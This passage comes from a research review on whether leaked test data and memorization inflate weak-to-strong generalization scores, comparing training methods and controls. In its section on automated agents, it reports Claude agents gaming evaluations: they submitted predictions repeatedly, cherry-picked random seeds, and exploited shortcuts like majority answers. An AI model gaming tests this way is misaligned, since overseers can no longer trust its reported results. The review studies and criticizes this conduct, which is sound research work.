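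| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 (ARC-Challenge) |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 (ARC-Challenge) |
| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 (HumanEval) |
| MBPP, semantic | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 (HumanEval) |

The gain of up to 22 points mentioned earlier was on MuSR. Scores rose as much on the unseen half as on the half with duplicates, so the model must have learned something about how to solve MuSR problems. Part of what it learned may have come from another model, because the finetuning data included step-by-step reasoning by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and better teachers produced larger gains.

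Spiesberger calls a gain shallow if it appears on new questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The evidence that the MuSR gain was shallow is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the TrueDetective benchmark before and after finetuning. A modest improvement in reasoning would probably not have shown up in those scores.

The study also finetuned the model on the non-duplicate items in Olmo's training data that most resembled MuSR. MuSR scores barely changed, which Spiesberger takes as evidence that training on similar topics alone doesn't produce the gain. But the search had found nothing much like a MuSR problem in that data, so the model may have trained on irrelevant text.

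The results on the other benchmarks are less clear. Training on exact copies of MBPP items helped mainly with those items, as expected from recall. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised scores on HumanEval, another Python benchmark, more than on MBPP itself, which looks like a general improvement in coding. Olmo's reinforcement learning data already contained about half of the ZebraLogic test set, so the "unseen" half of that benchmark was not really unseen.

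A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. Spiesberger estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. He applied this rate to MuSR by adding four semantic duplicates of each of 125 questions to a finetuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three base models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen questions than clean versions trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the clean version's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models provide better evidence, since their clean versions improved on their starting scores.

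The rate is realistic for a single question but less so for the whole benchmark. All 125 questions had duplicates at once, so the duplicates made up 5% of the finetuning data.

### Why the two studies disagree

In *HUBBLE*, training on inserted test items hardly improved performance on other questions from the same benchmark. In Spiesberger's experiments with MuSR, it helped with other questions as much as with the inserted items themselves. The choice of benchmark partly explains this difference, since training on exact copies of MBPP items in Spiesberger's experiments produced nearly the same pattern as in *HUBBLE*. MuSR problems may have more in common with one another than trivia questions do.

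The number of parameters can't explain the rest, because the largest models in *HUBBLE* were slightly larger than Olmo 3 7B. The amount of training may matter more. The *HUBBLE* models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion. Practice can bring out little reasoning in a model whose reasoning skills are weak, and a handful of examples won't teach it to reason. Within *HUBBLE*, the 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter models when the training data contained the same number of copies, so extra size helped with recall.

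The effect of model size seems to depend on the kind of later training. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that after reinforcement learning, their contaminated models also outscored the clean ones on GSMPlus and HumanEval, neither of which had been leaked. They also found that the advantage confined to leaked data shrank in larger models. From both results, they conclude that larger models turn leaked data into more general abilities. However, GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so some of its questions closely resemble leaked ones, as in ELLie.

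The stage of training is probably the most important difference. In *HUBBLE*, all the inserted material made up at most 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, and only part of it was test items. Spiesberger's duplicates made up 5% or more of a short finetuning run at the end of training. Wei and colleagues also found that timing matters within pretraining. Their 1-billion-parameter models had forgotten the inserted text by the end if they saw it only in the first quarter of training, but remembered more if they saw it only in the last quarter than if it was spread throughout.

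This seems to contradict Magar and Schwartz's result on early exposure, but they measured the use of stored labels after finetuning, while Wei and colleagues tested recall directly after pretraining.

The content of the examples differed too. The test items in *HUBBLE* were mostly questions with bare answers, so a model could learn the answer from them but not a method. Wei and colleagues themselves suspect that a few test examples in pretraining aren't enough to teach the task. Spiesberger's examples showed the reasoning, and there were enough of them for a model to learn a style of problem.

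A weak-to-strong student that was trained on a few quiz pages scattered over the web is probably like the *HUBBLE* models. It would improve on the leaked items but not on fresh ones, and that gain would be a measurement error. A student whose developer added worked problems late in training is closer to Olmo 3 on MuSR, and its PGR might be equally high on leaked and fresh items.

### Practice on the test task

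Developers often add such practice on purpose. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks in training. Examples are adding instruction data or question-answering templates to pretraining, and choosing the mix of pretraining text by how well trial models do on benchmarks. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test data.

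"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 outscored older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. All the models were then finetuned on the same task data, which for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. After finetuning, the newer models' lead disappeared, mainly because the older models improved so much.

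Finetuning the older models on different questions closed the gap, which should not have happened if the newer models owed their lead to memorized MMLU answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where the usual evaluation doesn't show the model the options together. Newer models had no clear lead there, but one appeared when the questions used MMLU's multiple-choice format, which points to skill with the format.

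*HUBBLE* weakens that further test somewhat. Its models failed to use memorized answers when the question format changed, so newer models could in principle have memorized ARC as multiple-choice questions and benefited only when tested in that format. But this wouldn't explain why finetuning on other benchmarks closed the gap on MMLU.

Weak-to-strong experiments already include some of this remedy, because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all train on the task before the test. A student with little practice on yes-or-no questions can therefore catch up, though perhaps not fully, and it has to learn from labels that are sometimes wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that the adjustment takes a significant amount of finetuning, and they trained on their roughly 100,000 questions three times. A student that trains twice on 13,000 weakly labeled pairs gets less than a tenth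 as many examples, counting repeats.

Practice can also affect how much a student appears to learn from its labels. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained each model by reinforcement learning on one labeled example, and then on the test questions themselves, where they rewarded answers that matched the model's own most common answer. In published results, finetuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. After this practice, the gap nearly vanished because the base model had caught up. The versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept a consistent lead.

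So a single correct label and the model's agreement with itself brought out most of what the finetuned models could do. A weak-to-strong student might likewise do well just by becoming familiar with the task. That would be real elicitation, but it would show little about the quality of the weak labels.

Wang and Heckel trained the models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half to check that they weren't just overfitting to the test. The models scored nearly the same on both halves. This check can't rule out recall from pretraining, because Qwen had probably memorized problems from both halves.

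### Whether domain knowledge is an artifact

Domain knowledge can raise PGR on every item, including those the model has never seen, and there is a good case that this gain is not an artifact. The experiment tests whether weak labels can bring out what a strong model already knows, so the student must know something about the subject. Removing that knowledge would also make the experiment less realistic, because future superhuman models will presumably have read almost everything humans have written about the subject they are supervised on.

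Yao and colleagues support this view with a mathematical model. In it, unlabeled pretraining data has one dominant direction, v, which stands for the main concept that pretraining picks up. The correct answers depend on another direction, v\*. The overlap between the two,

ρ = |v · v\*|,

measures how relevant the pretrained concept is to the task. For sufficiently hard tasks, a model with random starting weights learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If pretraining starts the student close enough to v\*, weak labels can pull it closer still, as in the simulation described earlier.

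The student in this model has no stored answers, and a relevant concept is enough for it to beat its supervisor. Because stored answers are absent, the model can't be used to test whether elicitation is easier when a student has read human-level answers than when it has learned the concept without them.

Domain knowledge may still make elicitation too easy because, as Burns and colleagues point out, abilities nobody displayed in the training data may be harder to draw out. Text about cells contains facts, but also questions followed by correct answers, and corrections of common mistakes. A student model trained on this text is well practiced in answering science questions correctly, so weak labels only have to indicate that its trainers want correct answers. A superhuman model judging whether a million lines of code are safe would have had no such practice.

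The main question is whether the way a model learned something affects how easily weak labels can elicit it. The image experiment suggests that elicitation can work without written answers, since its better student recovered nearly as much of the gap as students typically do on language tasks. But people recognize objects in photographs easily, and the pretrained image features may happen to suit that task well.

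By contrast, PGR was lowest in reward modeling, even though the student had surely read a great deal about what makes an answer helpful. Elicitation may be harder when pretraining text rarely contains the judgment that the labels require. The low PGR could also have other explanations, including the absence of leaked items.

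## Training methods that reinforce the student's own answers

Researchers mostly use PGR to compare training methods. They keep the supervisor, the pretrained student and the test set fixed, change how the student trains, and prefer the method with the highest score. A leaked test set can bias this comparison even though every method faces the same one, because methods can differ in how much of the student's recall they preserve. Many successful methods give the student's own answers more weight relative to the supervisor's, and the student is likely to be especially confident in labels it recalls.

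### How a leak can change the ranking

In the earlier example, a fifth of the items were memorized. The supervisor scored 0.60 on all items, and the ceiling scored 0.80 on clean items and 1.00 on memorized ones. The table adds three hypothetical training methods. Method A erases half of the student's stored labels, B preserves all of them, and C erases all of them but generalizes better.

| Method | Accuracy on clean items | Accuracy on memorized items | PGR on clean items | Reported PGR |
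|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.825 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.65 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

B beats A by 0.15, although the two are equally good on questions the student has to work out. C comes last even though it is the best on those questions.

If all three methods preserved every stored label, C would score 0.60 and the other two would each score 0.50. C would still rank first, but the leak would shrink its lead from 0.15 to 0.10. A leak can therefore reverse a ranking only if some methods preserve more recall than others.

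### The auxiliary confidence loss

The best-known method of this kind is the auxiliary confidence loss from the founding paper. Naive finetuning minimizes the cross-entropy CE(p, w) between the student's prediction p and the weak label w. Burns and colleagues added a second term:

L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, s)

Here s is the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight on it. The rounding threshold moves so that exactly half the pairs in each batch get a 1, because half the pairs in the dataset are right. The loss is equivalent to training on a single mixed target,

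t = (1 − α) · w + α · s

In the ribosome example, the supervisor gave a wrong pair a probability of 0.7 of being right, while the student, recalling the true answer, gave it 0.05, which rounds to 0. For the largest students, α reached 0.75, so the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Naive finetuning would push the student toward "yes" with a strength of 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. The mixed target reduces this to 0.175 − 0.05 = 0.125, about a fifth as much, and the push stops when the student's probability reaches 0.175, which is still a clear no. Even if the supervisor were certain of the wrong answer, the target would rise only to 0.25.

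For smaller students, α reached 0.5, which gives a target of 0.35 for the wrong answer. This still favors the right answer, but a supervisor that assigned the wrong answer a probability of 1 could raise the target to 0.5.

The weak labels have more influence at the start because the weight α rises from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the student first learns the task from its supervisor. For the ribosome pair, the target drops below 0.5 after about 8% of training. A student that started at 0.05 will probably still predict no at that point. A student that had to guess and started at 0.45 might already have drifted into the upper half of the batch. Its prediction would then round to 1, and with α at 0.75 the target would be 0.925, so the loss would reinforce the mistake.

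Confidence therefore matters mainly because it helps an answer survive the early phase. After that, rounding treats 0.05 and 0.45 alike.

The loss uses the mixed target only on training pairs. If those pairs leaked along with the test items, the loss reinforces the student's habit of comparing candidates with recalled answers. If only the test items leaked, the loss can still help by making the student copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes.

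### From 25% to nearly 80%

The confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning, and it sometimes failed to help when the supervisor and student were close in size.

Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss reduced agreement between student and supervisor, mostly on items the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with their supervisors. Students also unlearned less with this loss. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training at the best point, judged by the true labels, added 15 points to PGR with naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

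This is good evidence that the loss preserves correct answers the student would otherwise lose, but it doesn't show where those answers came from. A student that memorized "mitochondrion" from a quiz page and one that understands cells can both give the ribosome pair 0.05, and the loss treats them identically. The larger benefit for larger students doesn't show whether the answers come from recall or understanding either, because larger models do more of both.

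Some of the 22 datasets are more likely to have leaked than others, but readers can't tell whether those datasets had the largest gains. In the plots of individual datasets, random numbers replace the names for confidentiality.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give results by name for three of the datasets, with Qwen-14B as the student. They also tested their own method, which goes further than the confidence loss. They used correct labels from another dataset to train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, the method discards the weak label and trains the student on its own answer. Otherwise it uses the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

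| Supervisor and dataset | PGR, naive finetuning | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The confidence loss added about 15 points on SciQ with either supervisor. A memorized answer should help most on SciQ, because its questions call for a fact and come without a passage, while the other two datasets include a text to read. However, the loss also added 15 points on BoolQ with the better supervisor, and with the worse one it left the student less accurate on BoolQ than its supervisor. The quality of the student's early answers seems to matter at least as much as the type of question.

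The selective method ranked first in every row. If the student has memorized a question, it should correctly predict that its answer will be right, and the method then doesn't use the supervisor's label. For example, the student gave a 99.6% probability that it could correctly name the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated (cancer). Most people who have studied biology know this, so a high probability doesn't imply that the student had seen the question.

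### Doing without the student's opinion, or without a teacher

The most extreme methods have no supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm in which the pretrained model labels the whole dataset and fixes labels that contradict one another. The algorithm then divides the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, relabels the remaining part, and repeats. Any information the final model has about the answers must come from pretraining. If the dataset leaked into the pretraining data, the first round of labels could contain many recalled answers, and later rounds would extend whatever rule fits those answers to the rest of the dataset.

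At the other extreme, a method can filter weak labels without using the student at all. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of the supervisor's answers was right from the supervisor's internal activations. They trained this network on correct labels from MMLU, then used it to choose which weak labels to keep on five other question sets, including SciQ and OpenBookQA. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 supervisor and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student, the student averaged 73.8% before finetuning, 74.7% after finetuning on unfiltered weak labels, 80.9% on filtered ones and 81.2% on correct ones.

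So large gains don't require a method that favors the student's own answers. But filtering could still preserve recall indirectly. With a Qwen3 supervisor, 98% of the labels that survived the filter were correct, so they rarely contradict a recalled answer. The student would then retain its memorized answers about as well as the ceiling model does. This method's advantage over naive finetuning could therefore partly reflect recall, even though the student doesn't choose which labels it trains on.

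### Prompts and unlabeled text

Prompting doesn't change the student's weights, so it can't overwrite anything the student has memorized. Burns and colleagues found that a prompt with five weakly labeled examples worked poorly for small students. For the largest students, it matched or beat naive finetuning, though finetuning with the confidence loss was generally better.

They suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning because prompting may work especially well on tasks the model expects to see in text. If they are right, some of prompting's advantage over naive finetuning would disappear on new questions. This is plausible, but they left testing it to future work. The results also show that preserving recall isn't the only thing that matters, since the confidence loss changes the weights and still did better than prompting.

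Generative finetuning, the extra training on conversation text from the reward-modeling experiment, could leak a different kind of information. The student had no labels to memorize, and the text included the responses that raters liked least, so it shouldn't reveal which response a rater preferred. But any responses by humans or stronger models would show the student what a strong answer looks like, which is closer to domain knowledge than to item exposure.

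PGR also improved when the supervisor got the same extra training, so the gain doesn't depend on giving the student text that its supervisor never saw. Generative finetuning and stopping training at the best point according to the true labels together brought PGR to about 30–40%, close to the results on the language tasks and in chess. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting responses only from weaker models to remove the possible leak. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the gain would remain for a superhuman model, which would have no better answers to train on.

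### Agents that search for better methods

In the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, the AI agents were nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

The human researchers tuned four earlier methods: training on all weak labels, training only on confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. The agents raised it to 0.97 in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

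Part of that difference may come from selection. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, one agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set.

Many of the agents' methods draw on what the student already represents. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates true from false. It then gives little weight to training examples whose weak labels disagree with that direction. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps examples whose weak labels fit the way the student groups similar texts. But a method that relies only on the supervisor's confidence still reached 0.68. It trains first on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about,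 then on all of them. One of the methods the humans tuned is similar, but none of those got above 0.23, so details of training or selection must account for much of the improvement.

### Weak labels combined with the base model's prior

The clearest case of weighing student against teacher is a method called EM Posterior, which reached 0.78. It first asks the untrained student which of two responses is better, using several prompts and both orders, and records how strongly it prefers one. Next it estimates how often the supervisor errs on examples of each kind, based on how confident both models are and whether they agree. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

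P(true label | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | true label) × P(true label)

The last factor is the prior, which is the untrained student's own preference. The student trains on the resulting probabilities, its new predictions help re-estimate the supervisor's errors, and the cycle runs twice.

Applied to the ribosome pair, the prior probability that the pair is right would be 0.05. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and labels the pair as right. The new label is

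(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.11

The student would therefore train on a fairly confident "no", although its supervisor's label was "yes". If the student had been unsure, with a prior of 0.45, the new label would be 0.66, which agrees with the supervisor. A recalled answer corrects the training labels before finetuning begins, just as an answer the student had worked out would.

By the same calculation, if a pair is right but the student gives it only 0.05, the method turns the supervisor's correct label into a wrong one. This probably explains one of the failures when Wen and colleagues moved two of the agents' methods to new tasks, where the student judged solutions to math and programming problems. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made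 performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions (its answers without any examples or finetuning), which were much weaker on code than on math.

A prior that is too weak causes a different problem. In their unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, Wen and colleagues used EM Posterior on chat preferences and gained only 0.5 points. The base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit what the model knew because they only had it choose between "A" and "B" in a single token. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but EM Posterior scored 0.78, well below their best score of 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the best-scoring method would have worked.

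### Datasets that memorization should not solve

Wen and colleagues don't describe how they made sure that a model couldn't solve their datasets just by memorizing pretraining data. They describe removing other shortcuts, for example by balancing right and wrong solutions at every difficulty level in the coding data, but a model could still use memorized answers on the balanced data.

The design of the coding task offers some protection against memorization. Various language models wrote the solutions that the student had to judge, so the web is unlikely to contain them with labels attached. Most of the human-tuned methods also scored only around 0.2, which would be surprising if the student could easily recall the test labels.

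New solutions offer less protection in math, because a student that remembers a problem's final answer can use it to grade any solution. The math test used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition. The 2024 problems were public before the Qwen3 models appeared in 2025, so the student could have seen them in pretraining. An older Qwen model had memorized many problems from another math benchmark, but that doesn't show that the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had memorized the 2024 AIME problems. If it had, the methods that rely on the student's own predictions would have gained the most.

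The agents found other ways to do well in math and coding without learning from the supervisor. They noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and they ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues also found that methods exploiting patterns in the data scored well on separate tests meant to differ from the training data. A method that exploits leaked answers could pass such a test if the new questions had also leaked.

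A later study by some of the same researchers closed several of these loopholes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train models to avoid failures such as deception, a task without weak supervisors. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, never saw test examples, and weren't allowed to use benchmark data. An additional benchmark for each failure was hidden from them entirely. For one failure, concealing uncertainty, the hidden benchmark was apparently based on SciQ. These rules keep test answers from the agents, but the pretraining data of the models they train may have included the same questions.

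## Tests that separate retrieval from generalization

Hiding test answers from researchers and their agents does not stop the student from recalling answers it memorized during pretraining. To measure how much this recall adds to PGR, researchers need comparisons in which recall would change the score but other factors would not. The easiest comparisons reuse existing results, while the most informative one requires two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text included the test.

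No published study appears to report PGR separately for memorized and clean items, so the existing evidence is indirect.

### Language, chess and reward modeling

The student had probably seen a larger share of the test for some of the founding paper's three kinds of task than for others, so comparing scores across them is a rough way to separate retrieval from generalization.

| | Language | Chess | Reward modeling |
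|---|---|---|---|
| Probable exposure | Public questions, often with answers | Games, with the moves people played | No ratings, since the data is private |
| Student's output | Yes or no | A move | The better of two responses |
| Weak labels | Probabilities | Single moves | Probabilities |
| Finetuning | Up to 2 passes, with early stopping | 5 passes, no early stopping | 1 pass, no early stopping |
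| PGR with naive finetuning | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 0 to over 40% | Usually about 10% |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Changes little |

Recall could explain why language ranks highest, but so could most of the other rows in the table. It is also unclear whether the chess answers were less exposed than the language answers. The puzzles come from a public lichess.org database, and Burns and colleagues say only that the pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher.

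Changing the training also shrinks some of the differences. In chess, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, and so on up to the student. This raised PGR considerably for large students, so the low chess scores were partly due to the difference in size between supervisor and student. Bootstrapping helped only a little in language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. But generative finetuning and better stopping together brought the PGR for reward modeling close to that of the other two settings.

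The ranking is therefore weak evidence of recall. A better comparison would keep the task and training the same and vary only exposure, for example by using one public and one private set of science questions.

### Students that cannot have memorized the labels

Burns and colleagues ran their image experiment to check whether weak supervision works without pretraining leakage. AlexNet labeled 40,000 ImageNet photographs, and the researchers tested the students on 10,000 others. Each student was a linear classifier that took its input from a frozen DINO model, which had never seen class labels.

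| Student's DINO model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ViT student gained more accuracy than the ResNet student but had a lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher. Both results show that a student can recover around half of the gap without memorized labels.

The image results don't show how much leakage adds to PGR in language tasks. Even if language students also recover half of the gap, recall may have contributed, because they might have recovered only a fifth without it. Photographs and science questions differ too much for one PGR to serve as a baseline for the other. For instance, AlexNet's mistakes may be harder to copy than a small language model's. The image students' features were also frozen, so weak labels could not damage them. That difference probably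 matters less, since Burns and colleagues found similar trends when they froze the language models.

The checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues also provides evidence from language models. They used 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, each supervised by a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. The tasks were to judge which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. The Pythia students began to beat their supervisor after roughly the first 15 snapshots, and their accuracy eventually levelled off.

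The timing of this improvement can't by itself rule out memorization. But Pythia can't have memorized the ratings, because its pretraining text, a 2020 collection called the Pile, is older than the two preference datasets, which date from 2022. Its students still learned to beat their supervisor as pretraining progressed. OLMo is newer and might have seen the ratings, but its results followed the same pattern.

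This is good evidence that pretraining can help without leaking labels, at least when the task is judging responses. It doesn't show how PGR changes during pretraining, because the main results compare the student's accuracy with the supervisor's and leave out the ceiling. The ceiling presumably rises as pretraining continues, so PGR could stay flat while the student improves. Researchers could use the same method to test for recall on a public benchmark by running the experiment on snapshots from just before and just after the model was trained on the test. They would need to know the order of the training data.

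Theory gives another reason to expect gains without stored answers. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze small neural networks that learn to predict a reward. The reward is a sum of several tasks,

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

where each task depends on the input x only through one direction, θ. Pretraining has narrowed down where each θ lies, to a subspace with s dimensions, but has not identified θ itself. The weak supervisor's labels supply the missing information for one task.

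The number of examples the student needs provably grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, however many dimensions the input has. If the input has 10,000 dimensions and the subspace has 100, the student needs about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner that didn't know the subspace would need on the order of 10,000. The student in this theoretical model has learned which features matter and has no answers to recall.

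However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student outperforms its supervisor on the task being taught, because the supervisor's error limits how precisely the student can find θ. The student's advantage is that it learns this task while keeping its skill at the others, and *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a similar advantage. Both accounts explain how weak labels can elicit a skill, but they explain less about why a student would have a high PGR on a single benchmark.

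### Scoring memorized and clean items separately

For language tasks, the simplest control is to split the test items into memorized and clean groups and calculate PGR for each. This requires the models' predictions and a test for memorization, such as checking whether the model can complete a question from its opening words, but no new training. If PGR is 0.50 overall but 0.25 on clean items, the overall figure is a poor guide to how the student would do on new questions.

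The result depends heavily on how accurately the test sorts memorized items from clean ones. In the earlier worked example, a fifth of the items were memorized, and PGR was 0.50 on all items and 0.25 on the clean ones. Suppose the test finds only half of the memorized items. The rest then make up a ninth of the supposedly clean group. The student scores 0.689 on that group and the ceiling 0.822, so PGR is 0.089/0.222 = 0.40. PGR has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40 instead of 0.25, so the control has removed less than half of the inflation.

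It is quite possible to miss half of the memorized items, since models can use labels they fail to produce when prompted, as Magar and Schwartz found. When a model writes out its solutions, another test is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1. This roughly halved the scores of models that had seen at most 10 copies of the test set, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token stops a model from reproducing the rest of a long memorized solution. The test is of little use for students that answer yes or no, because their answer is a single label.

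Sorting also can't show that recall caused the difference. Questions that appear often on the web may be about well-known facts, which a student can answer without having memorized the question. PGR might then be higher on the memorized group even if the student never used a memorized label.

PGR estimates are noisier for small groups of items. In the earlier override example, the student corrected its supervisor on 20 of 100 items and wrongly overruled it on 8. With that much disagreement and a gap of 20 points, PGR has a standard error of about 0.08 on 1,000 items and 0.26 on 100, even if the gap is known exactly. A hundred memorized items would not be enough to tell a PGR of 0.25 from one of 0.50.

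### Sorting items by which models answer correctly

Goel and colleagues sorted test items into four groups, according to whether the weak supervisor and the ceiling model each got them right. The informative groups are the two where only one of these models was correct, because the student's answer to a yes-or-no question must then match one model or the other.

The student correctly answered 71.9% of the items that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, and 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the first figure to elicitation and the second to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

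The student matched the ceiling model's answer in 71.9% of disagreements when the ceiling model was right and in 57.8% when it was wrong, so it evidently did not follow its own pretrained answer at a fixed rate. The difference may be because the student learned something from the supervisor, or because it was less confident in its own answer on the items the ceiling model got wrong.

The 42.2% is also below the 50% that guessing would give, which makes it weaker evidence of transferred knowledge. Two copies of a model trained on different labels will disagree on some borderline items by chance, and the student will get some of those right. Training a second ceiling model with a different random seed would show how often it is right on the same items. If it is right much less than 42.2% of the time, the supervisor probably passed on some knowledge.

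If the supervisor adds knowledge that the ceiling model lacks, the usual ceiling is too low. Goel and colleagues' wider estimate, which includes that knowledge, is 89.2% instead of 86.3%. Using the higher ceiling lowers performance gap recovered (PGR) from 46% to 33%, even though the student is unchanged. Leaked test answers could at the same time make the usual ceiling too high, because the ceiling model may recall answers it couldn't work out.

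The same sorting could help detect recall if researchers also knew which items the student had memorized. If recall matters, the 71.9% figure should be higher for memorized items than for clean items of similar difficulty.

Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. They attribute this to the two models knowing different things. But a student that has memorized answers its supervisor hasn't will also make different mistakes, so leakage could contribute to the correlation.

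### Starting from the untrained student

PGR counts all of the student's performance above its supervisor's, including what the student could already do before training. A zero-shot baseline, which is the student's score when prompted without examples or finetuning, can separate that existing ability from what the student gained in training.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, built this baseline into their metric. They trained models on easy questions with correct labels and tested them on hard ones, for example training on science questions for grades 3 to 5 and testing on grade 8. Their metric is called supervision gap recovered (SGR):

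SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms measure a model's accuracy on hard questions: after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and without training. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as the baseline because it can greatly outperform a trained weak model, as it did in their experiments. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%.

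SGR also works for weak labels if the student's accuracy replaces "easy" and the ceiling's replaces "hard". If a model scores 72% both before and after training on weak labels, its PGR can be 60%, but its SGR is 0%. SGR can also be higher than PGR. In Goel and colleagues' averages, the student rose from 75.1% to 82.5% and the ceiling was 86.3%, which gives an SGR of 66% and a PGR of 46%. Their untrained student was less accurate than its supervisor, so SGR counts the improvement it needed to match the supervisor as well as the improvement beyond that.

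SGR removes the effect of memorized items only if the untrained student can already use what it recalls. Suppose that in the worked example the untrained model scores 0.62 on clean items, the trained student 0.65, and the ceiling 0.80, so SGR is 0.03/0.18 = 0.17. If a fifth of the test is memorized, the trained student scores 0.72 overall and the ceiling 0.84. If the untrained model also recalls the memorized answers perfectly, it scores 0.696 overall, and SGR is (0.72 − 0.696)/(0.84 − 0.696), which is still 0.17. If it can't use those answers until finetuning teaches it the format, it scores only 0.62 overall, and SGR rises to 0.10/0.22 = 0.45.

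In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues measured zero-shot performance by prompting models to respond with 1 if an answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Most model sizes did poorly with this unfamiliar format, and only the largest did well. A low zero-shot score may therefore mean that the model failed to interpret the output instructions. Researchers would get a fairer baseline by trying several prompts, as long as they chose the best one using questions outside the test set. Hase and colleagues report high SGRs, but these don't rule out leakage because the experiments used public benchmarks such as ARC and GSM8K.

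The zero-shot baseline is easier to trust in chess because Burns and colleagues gave the model each puzzle as a list of the moves leading up to the position, the same format as the games in its pretraining data. Some students fell below this baseline even after training on 50,000 weakly labeled puzzles.

PGR can be positive even when weak training makes the student worse. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the untrained student 40%, the trained student 35% and the ceiling 70%. PGR is 15/50 = 0.30, which looks like moderate success, but SGR is −5/30 = −0.17. The trained student beats its supervisor only because it kept some of the ability it had before weak training.

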